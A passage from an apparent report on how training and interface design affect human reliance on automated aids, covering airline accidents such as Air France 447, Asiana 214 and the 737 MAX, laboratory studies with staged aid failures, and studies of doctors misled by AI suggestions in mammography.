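Airlines can also teach hand flying badly. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 lost its tail fin after leaving New York because the first officer had pushed hard on the left and right rudder pedals in turn. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that parts of the airline's course on recovering an aircraft by hand had contributed to the accident.

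In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. A working group of regulators, companies and researchers updated that work in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that the group found weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, awareness of speed and altitude, and reliance on automation. The group wanted the FAA to set standards giving pilots more chances to practise.

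### Air France 447: an unpractised takeover

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, as designed. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The aircraft would have stayed safe if they had kept its nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged.

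Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain came back after about a minute and a half, but none of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They could not have learned these skills in their daily work, because airlines have to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Pilots can practise taking over at that altitude only in a simulator.

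Lack of practice is only part of the explanation. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude in much the same way and landed safely. This crew also had misleading cues in the cockpit. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the data, and it sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, disappeared and came back several times, sometimes indicating that the nose should go up. The BEA thought the bars might have led the crew to believe that their actions were correct. If so, the pilots also made a commission error, which better handling skills alone might not have prevented.

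### Asiana 214: a misunderstood mode

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The runway's electronic glide path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down. But the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot started to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still stop the aircraft from getting too slow.

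The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, below its target speed of 137. None of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on the falling speed until the last few seconds. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The NTSB found that the crew had misunderstood the automation and monitored the speed poorly. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for not explaining the autothrottle's logic well enough.

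Asiana encouraged its pilots to use all the automation available, so they had little practice at this kind of approach, and the NTSB wanted the airline to allow more hand flying. But hand flying with the autothrottle on might not have corrected the pilot's mistaken belief, because in most other modes the autothrottle would have maintained the speed, which would have seemed to confirm the belief.

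### How much skill do pilots lose?

Simulator studies give a better idea than accidents of how common these weaknesses are. In one study, published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010, Michael Gillen had 30 experienced US airline pilots fly with only the basic instruments that would remain after an automation failure. The pilots needed a 4 on a five-point scale to meet the FAA's standard. Their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Gillen had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some may never have been good at flying this way.

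*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) provides better evidence of skill loss. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice also predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, but the results are roughly what one would expect if unused skills fade.

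In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

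If Casner and colleagues are right, pilots who steer by hand while following the magenta line on the navigation display are practising the skill they retain best. They would also need to switch off some of the displays to practise the skill that fades.

Monitoring automation can be difficult even for trained pilots. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots often didn't check that the mode they had chosen was active, and they missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the flight. Training pilots to look at the display more often would not help them understand it.

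Ordinary training may also make pilots look better prepared than they are. In another NASA study, from 2013, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures, some presented as they are in training and others by surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and consistently, but their responses to the surprise versions were less appropriate and varied much more.

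### What auditors found in 2016

Members of Congress asked the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General to check whether the FAA ensured that airlines trained pilots to monitor automation and fly by hand. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and concluded that the FAA had no adequate process to ensure this.

Auditors reviewed 19 simulator training plans and found that only five specifically mentioned monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered it in courses on cockpit teamwork, but those courses gave pilots little guidance on how to divide their attention between several tasks. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for pilots' call-outs during a flight.

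The FAA had issued a safety alert in January 2013 encouraging airlines to promote hand flying, but two of the nine airlines still discouraged it in normal conditions. One told pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and allowed hand flying only in "low-threat" environments. Although this resembled the FAA's advice, the airline's managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. With a sample of nine, the true share of airlines that discouraged hand flying could have been anything from a few per cent to more than half.

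Tests also gave pilots a reason to avoid practising flying by hand. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake while someone is grading them. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand.

Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but said that nobody had checked the figure across the industry. Even if it is right overall, the share varies widely with the length of the flight. Ten per cent of a one-hour flight is six minutes, a plausible time to spend flying by hand during take-off and landing, but 10% of a 12-hour flight is 72 minutes, far more than most long-haul pilots would spend. Long-haul pilots also share the landings with relief crews.

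The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and grade pilots. They cited an NTSB review that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents involving crew error. The review covered only accidents, so it doesn't show how often similar lapses occur on safe flights. The FAA refused to base training on such measures but agreed to write guidance on pilots' monitoring duties.

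### What the FAA now asks trainers to do

The FAA collected its advice in an advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022). The circular is not legally binding. It describes one acceptable way for airlines to meet the regulations, and they can propose others. Separate regulations do require some of the training it covers, including stall recovery and manually flown departures and arrivals.

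In the circular, the FAA partly abandons Vanderburgh's levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director in ways that don't fit a simple ranking, so the FAA advises airlines to define only the highest and lowest levels, with everything on or everything off. It also wants them to focus their policies on the aircraft's path and not just on the equipment, because a policy about automation alone can shift responsibility from the pilots to the system. One pilot therefore counts as "flying" even when the autopilot is on, and the other monitors.

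The FAA asks trainers to teach pilots to compare the aircraft's actual path with the one they expect, and to plan other work around the moments when a deviation is most likely. A monitoring pilot who sees a problem should point it out, then suggest a correction, then take the controls if the other pilot doesn't respond. Pilots should also learn "reasonableness checks", quick rules of thumb for spotting badly wrong figures, because automated systems are "correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong". The FAA cites an industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in using automated systems or entering data into them.

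Training in mode awareness should teach pilots to read the mode display, explain what each mode does to the aircraft and anticipate what will happen next. Pilots should check the display after every selection and every distraction. A pilot trained to explain how the autothrottle behaves in each mode would have had a better chance of avoiding the Asiana 214 crew's mistake.

The FAA's examples also cover when not to intervene. If the aircraft rolls left when the pilot wanted to turn right, the pilot should disconnect the automation immediately. But if the aircraft sinks slightly below its path while the system is already giving commands to escape a dangerous wind, the pilot may do better not to interfere. These examples come closer to teaching calibrated reliance than a general warning about automation would.

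Airlines should encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, sometimes without the flight director. The captain decides when this is appropriate, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules and quotas such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

The FAA wants simulator training to include surprises, such as unexpected takeovers from automation, as well as familiar exercises. It also wants exercises to continue to a realistic end. For example, if the motor that trims the aircraft starts running uncommanded, the exercise should begin when the fault does and continue until landing, rather than stop once the pilots have completed the first steps from memory.

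The FAA lists the circular as active, but it's hard to tell how much difference it has made. Each airline still writes its own learning objectives, and the officials the auditors interviewed had no industry-wide count of hand flying to compare later years against.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: training settled before service

Airlines can teach pilots about a system only if the manufacturer describes it. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

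MCAS automatically moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It did not give pilots a warning or a recommendation that they could accept or reject.

Boeing decided early on that pilots of the previous 737 should be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. A new system that seemed to need explaining to pilots could therefore cost Boeing money.

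Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a stabiliser fault and start to correct it within about four seconds. In the version that entered service, MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The stabiliser would therefore move about 1.1 degrees if the pilot took four seconds to react, and the full 2.5 if the pilot took ten. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

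In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff responsible for training did not know that Boeing had expanded MCAS to work at low speeds. They approved a conversion course with no simulator session, which many pilots completed on a tablet in about two hours. In the earlier formula, Boeing was relying on c being close to 1, even though the pilots did not know that the system existed.

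On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX repeatedly activated MCAS after take-off from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had had the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but they could not be relied on to do so.

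The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the stabiliser moving, but not to the other effects of a failed sensor. The Lion Air crew also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The fault looked different from the one in the standard drill because MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and started again about five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the trim motor from pushing the nose down, but this did not stop MCAS, so experience on the older aircraft could mislead pilots.

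After the crash Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA ordered them to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX switched off the electric trim, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. The electric trim then came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. The written reminder had given pilots no practice at turning the wheel under such a load.

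Better training would not have made the original design acceptable, because MCAS depended on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. When the FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after crashes that had killed 346 people, it required Boeing to have MCAS compare two sensors and activate only once per event. It also required simulator training for every MAX pilot, which Boeing had tried to avoid. The training included practice with the manual wheel and a take-off with a false sensor reading.

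### Preparing crews for machine-learning aids

Regulators have so far made more progress on how to certify cockpit aids that learn from data than on how to train the crews who will use them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In a paper for a conference in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human role to be workable, with training, clear responsibility and a way to override the system and recover. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people:

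| Level | What the AI does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | The whole decision |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Deciding, with the AI's help |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Cooperating with the AI and overseeing it |
| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Little or no intervention in real time |

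Pilots using a Level 1 aid mainly need training in judging its advice, while those using a Level 2 system would need the monitoring and takeover skills that pilots already struggle to maintain. In June 2026 EASA released further draft guidance and took comments on it until August. The draft covers Level 3, where EASA (2026) envisages the human user being remote or absent.

Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists adapting training to AI and assessing the risks of lost skills and gaps in competence among the objectives for organisations, but it does not set out a syllabus. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that a second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, so any specific duties for airlines and flight schools will probably come later.

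One part of the European proposal should make training easier, because EASA would not allow certified systems to keep learning while in service. Developers would have to introduce changes through controlled updates, so pilots would use the same version of the aid on every flight until the next update. An update could still change where the aid makes mistakes, and pilots would need to know about that.

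Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that schools should teach the different levels of AI but concentrate on Level 1 for now. He said EASA did not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It would rule out giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, whatever training the crew had.

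The FAA is handling machine learning one application at a time. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an early case in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. Collins gave the FAA evidence about the network's design, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how it could meet the existing rules. The network only advises, and Collins chose this function partly because a mistake would do little harm.

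That makes it a sensible first case for certification but a poor test of training. A pilott who receives a bad altitude recommendation usually has time to check it against the weather, the fuel and the aircraft's weight, so the FAA's advice on reasonableness checks works well here. The advice would be much less useful if pilots had only a few seconds to judge an aid's recommendation, or if its mistakes looked as plausible as its correct answers.

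## Laboratory training with staged failures

Researchers can isolate the effect of training in a laboratory by training similar people in different ways and then making the same aid fail at the same moment. Accidents don't allow this comparison because the crews involved also differed in their equipment, staffing and luck. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran experiments of this kind in the 2000s. People who had seen an aid fail checked it more than people who had only heard that it could fail, and in the largest experiment they also followed less of its wrong advice. But the effect was limited to the kind of failure they had experienced, and the researchers tested it within hours of the training.

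### The simulated life-support system

The participants, nearly all engineering students, supervised a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The participant must then find the cause and choose the right repair from a menu. The alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so participants soon learn of their mistake.

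A decision aid sounds the alarm, identifies the fault and recommends what to do. Participants can check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. The researchers use the clicks as a record of what each person looked at.

For every fault, the researchers determined in advance which readings were needed to confirm the diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, counted two to four such readings for most faults. A participant's checking score is the share of these readings they opened before ordering the repair. Opening three of four gives a score of 0.75, and accepting the diagnosis without opening any gives zero. Researchers can use the score to detect complacency even when the aid is right.

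Participants also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, which gave them a reason to check the aid's diagnoses less carefully. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one that the readings clearly contradicted. Participants had already spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand.

The researchers warned all participants that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. The training experiments therefore compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failure.

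### How far a warning goes

Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of a warning alone. They gave each of 42 students one of three versions of the aid, none of which made a mistake during training, and had another 14 work without one. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The aid was still worth having. Students with the aid ordered the right repair first time for almost all of the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly, while students without it did so for about 91%. If everyone who rejected the one wrong diagnosis then found the right one, the aided students got about 98% of all 19 faults right.

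### Wrong diagnoses in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures in training adds anything to a warning about them. Some of their 24 participants encountered false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. According to the summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), people who had encountered false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

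There is weaker evidence that participants who had seen the aid fail in training also made fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the wrong diagnosis in the test. These five had generally checked less, and skipping checks was more common among participants who had never seen the aid fail. But with two groups of 12, the difference in errors would have been statistically significant only if all five people had been in the same group.

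People who had encountered false diagnoses in training checked more than the others when the aid reported a fault, but not when it reported nothing.

### Missed alarms in training

The companion study by Bahner and colleagues reversed the training. All 24 participants, one of whom the researchers later excluded, practised on ten faults. For half of the participants, the aid raised no alarm for two of the faults. The experimenter had participants record each fault and gave them feedback, so that they would notice the ones the aid had missed. The aid's diagnoses were always right during training.

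In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Measure in the test | Only heard that the aid could fail | Also met two missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
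| Share of useful readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

(For the last two rows, the study gives one average for everyone and found no difference between the groups.)

Experiencing missed alarms in training made people watch the system more closely in quiet periods, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that came without an alarm. People who had only been warned about missed alarms did almost as well on the second such fault, because they had by then experienced a missed alarm themselves. Much of the benefit of training with failures may therefore come from people experiencing their first failure in a simulator instead of at work.

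The training had no measurable effect on commission errors, though with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate one. But the earlier experiment found the same pattern in reverse, which makes it more likely that the training's effect is specific to the kind of failure staged.

### Why the lesson stays narrow

People depend on an alarm system both when they act on its alarms and when they relax because it is silent. A missed alarm shows that silence doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show whether a diagnosis is right. The two failures also require different habits. People have to look for problems when nothing seems wrong to catch a missed fault, but to catch a wrong diagnosis they have to open particular readings after the alarm and compare them with the aid's report.

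Bahner and colleagues regard this as a sensible response. Their participants had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis in training, so they had no reason to distrust that function. Distrusting the whole aid after one missed alarm would have looked more like general doubt than calibrated reliance. An earlier experiment by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function to another, so people may not judge each function separately in every system.

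Bahner and colleagues advise that training include failures of every important function. This would be manageable for an aid with two functions but harder for Patriot, whose software can go wrong in many ways. The advice is consistent with the errors that Patriot crews kept making in unfamiliar test situations after 2003.

### First and second failures

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a larger group of 88 students to study what happens after an aid fails. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the main session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many people in each group followed that final diagnosis.

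| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Had not seen the aid fail | Had seen it fail once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| All participants | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one failure reduced commission errors by more than three-quarters overall, a statistically significant difference. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected a long error-free run to make people more careless.

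Almost all of the benefit came from the people who saw only five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw 20, the difference was three errors against two, which is too small to mean much. The effect of the training may have been fading after two hours, or the numbers may be too small to show a remaining benefit.

The checking scores support the second explanation. Among people who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly over the session. Their trust, however, dropped sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered as the aid kept getting diagnoses right. A trainer who relied on trust questionnaires would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, although people were still checking almost all the essential readings.

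The extra checking also took no measurable additional time.

### Looking without seeing

In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. These 11 spent less time on each reading than the people who caught the mistake.

Reichenbach and colleagues investigated this by stopping the simulation as soon as participants accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis and asking what they had seen. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had not checked everything. Four had checked everything but could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

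This limits what a rule like "always verify" can achieve, because a person can complete every step of a check without taking in the result. In the eye-tracking study, Boeing 747 pilots similarly looked at their mode display without taking in what it showed. Training might help by having people predict a reading before they open it, but the Berlin group did not test this.

### What "cannot be prevented" means

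Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-wrote the Berlin studies, which recommend exposure to automation failures as a possible countermeasure. The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". On that reading, the review's conclusion is correct, but an organisation can't use it to decide whether training is worthwhile.

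The conclusion is better supported for instructions than for training. Everyone in the Berlin experiments heard a clear warning, yet among people who had not yet encountered a wrong diagnosis, the share who followed one ranged from 20% in one experiment to about 74% in another. Skitka's students were told that they must verify directives, but they also followed many wrong ones. In the largest Berlin experiment, only 5% of people who had already encountered one wrong diagnosis followed another, though the sample was small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

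Such a reduction improves decisions overall only if it outweighs any increase in rejected correct advice. Suppose an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Based on the 88-person experiment, people without failure exposure would catch about 40 of the aid's 50 errors, and people with it would catch about 48, a gain of eight correct decisions. If the training also led people to reject nine more of the 950 correct diagnoses, they would do slightly worse than before.

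Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how many correct diagnoses people rejected. The number was probably small, because anyone who understood the readings in this simulation could tell whether a diagnosis was correct. A doctor can't be as sure when looking at an ambiguous scan, so more checking could lead doctors to reject more correct diagnoses.

Other research suggests that this danger is real. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice cut people's accuracy on a task about art from 51% to 34%. The people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them were probably just reluctant to take advice.

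### Teaching people an AI's weak spots

The experimenters chose when the Berlin aid failed. With a real AI system, someone first has to find out where it fails and then describe those cases so that users can recognise them.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied this for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Their starting point was a 2023 study in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5, now an old model, tended to fail on multiple-choice exam questions. The teaching did not improve people's accuracy with the AI's help, although similar teaching had worked for an image-recognition system.

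Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may recognise that the AI will fail without knowing the answer themselves. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail.

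This study tested training, and its measure is closer to discrimination than a count of errors would be. But it had no control group, and people may improve on a second attempt at the same questions even without training. The training also made predictions worse on some topics. For questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit.

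It may be harder to teach users where a better model fails. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. These counts leave out a further type with zero accuracy. A user who learned GPT-4o's weak spot perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of the errors counted. If a model gets a third of the problems of one type wrong, a user who avoids it for that whole type also gives up two correct answers for every wrong one.

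In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter form of teaching on 418 people in Britain. Participants received one of five introductions to an AI system before judging 15 of its assessments of skin lesions. Only one introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. It showed that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same.

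Working through the 15 skin-lesion cases did not improve people's calibration, whereas a single failure changed behaviour in the Berlin experiments. This is probably because the Berlin participants found out when the aid was wrong, while the people judging skin lesions did not see the correct diagnoses. Using an aid exposes people to its failures only if they notice them. The skin-lesion study also measured trust rather than behaviour, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed wrong advice less often.

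### Changing the interface instead

Many recent experiments change the interface instead of training the user. A popular method makes people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance. Reducing overreliance may lead to underreliance, as it seems to have done for many of Berger's participants.

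Answering first doesn't necessarily teach people much either. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. When people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. People learned more when the AI explained the relevant facts without recommending an answer.

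Showing people an AI's uncertainty can make them rely on it more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with chatbot answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting individual words the model was unsure of made people agree with it more. Showing its uncertainty about each step of its reasoning led them to search the internet less and open fewer links, so a display meant to encourage caution partly replaced independent checking. No version reliably improved accuracy.

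Splitting up the work looks more promising. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found some benefit from questions prompting users to examine the AI's suggestion, but users who saw a comparison display still tended to follow wrong advice.

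*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations of an AI's output were often not enough to reduce automation bias, but that greater effort to verify the output reduced complacency.

Interface changes, such as Patriot's Weapon Safe switch and an accuracy nudge that researchers have tested on physicians, reach every user without any teaching. Training is supposed to stay with the person, but an interface change stops working when someone removes it, unless users have learned something from it.

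### Does the training last?

None of these experiments shows that the effect of training lasts. The Berlin participants experienced the staged failures and took the test on the same day. Stringham and colleagues retested people on questions they had already seen, within a single session of at most 75 minutes. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on real systems develops over months and years, a process that a laboratory study has to compress into a few hours.

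Evidence from related skills is mixed on how long the benefits last. Trattner notes that the effects of measures to help people resist false claims have usually faded within weeks or months where anyone has checked. But lessons, given in schools or by podcast, on rules for judging claims about medical treatments still helped a year later. Their benefits may have lasted longer because general rules, unlike corrections of particular claims, remain useful on new topics.

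Trattner's theory is that people retain what they practise by checking for themselves. It predicts that learners who believe an AI is fallible will judge better without it months later, even if they never saw it make a mistake, because their doubt led them to check more. If the exercise already forces everyone to check, the advantage should disappear. So far the theory rests on simulations. If it is right, trainers could get some of the benefit of staged failures by designing exercises that people can't complete by copying the aid.

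People can also retain an AI's errors. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. The trainees later reproduced the bias when deciding without the AI, although they were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of case the AI had got right. Learners who practise with a flawed aid and don't find out about its errors may therefore absorb them.

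There is just as little evidence that training transfers to new failures. The Berlin experiments tested for transfer only between two functions of one aid and found none. In another part of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the researchers made an AI worse partway through a task. People's performance fell sharply, then only partly recovered as they adapted. Real aids change with every software update, so a hospital or an air-defence unit that trained its staff on last year's errors would have to find the new errors and retrain them.

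## Doctors in training: image-reading aids and the medical curriculum

Doctors spend years learning to diagnose, but medicine has few established ways of teaching them to work with automated diagnostic aids. In experiments that gave radiologists deliberately wrong advice, junior radiologists usually accepted more of it than senior ones, though senior ones also accepted a good deal. Health services and medical schools have begun to advise teachers on what to cover, but this guidance falls well short of aviation's compulsory checks. European law will require hospitals to have trained people oversee high-risk aids, but for medical devices the requirement starts only in August 2028.

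### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Radiologists sort mammograms into the categories of a standard system called BI-RADS, which helps decide the next step, such as another routine screening or a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

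The table combines their results with the readers' average mammography experience, as reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
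| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

(The press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the last group more than 15 years on average, which may include other radiology work.)

In the earlier formula, f was about 0.2 in every group, while c rose from 0.20 to 0.46 with experience. The senior readers were therefore better at telling wrong advice from right, not just more sceptical. But they still chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

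If these percentages describe the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right overall and the very experienced readers about 71%. The aid was right 70% of the time, so the very experienced readers, with more than a decade of practice, did only about one point better than someone who copied every suggestion.

The inexperienced readers had some reason to defer to the AI. They gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. They had also just seen it make ten correct suggestions in a row, which is the opposite of failure exposure.

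The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't measure the harm done by wrong advice, because the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms and nobody read any of them without a suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to categorise. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since the choice between neighbouring categories can be a matter of judgement.

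### From planted errors to real screening

Experimenters insert errors into an aid's output because a good aid makes too few to study. This is a sensible way to test whether doctors can be misled, but it can't show how often they are misled at work, where the errors are rarer and occur in different cases.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the wrong advice swayed the radiologists in 36% of the altered cases when they saw it before deciding. The researchers presented this as a demonstration that AI can sway radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in screening.

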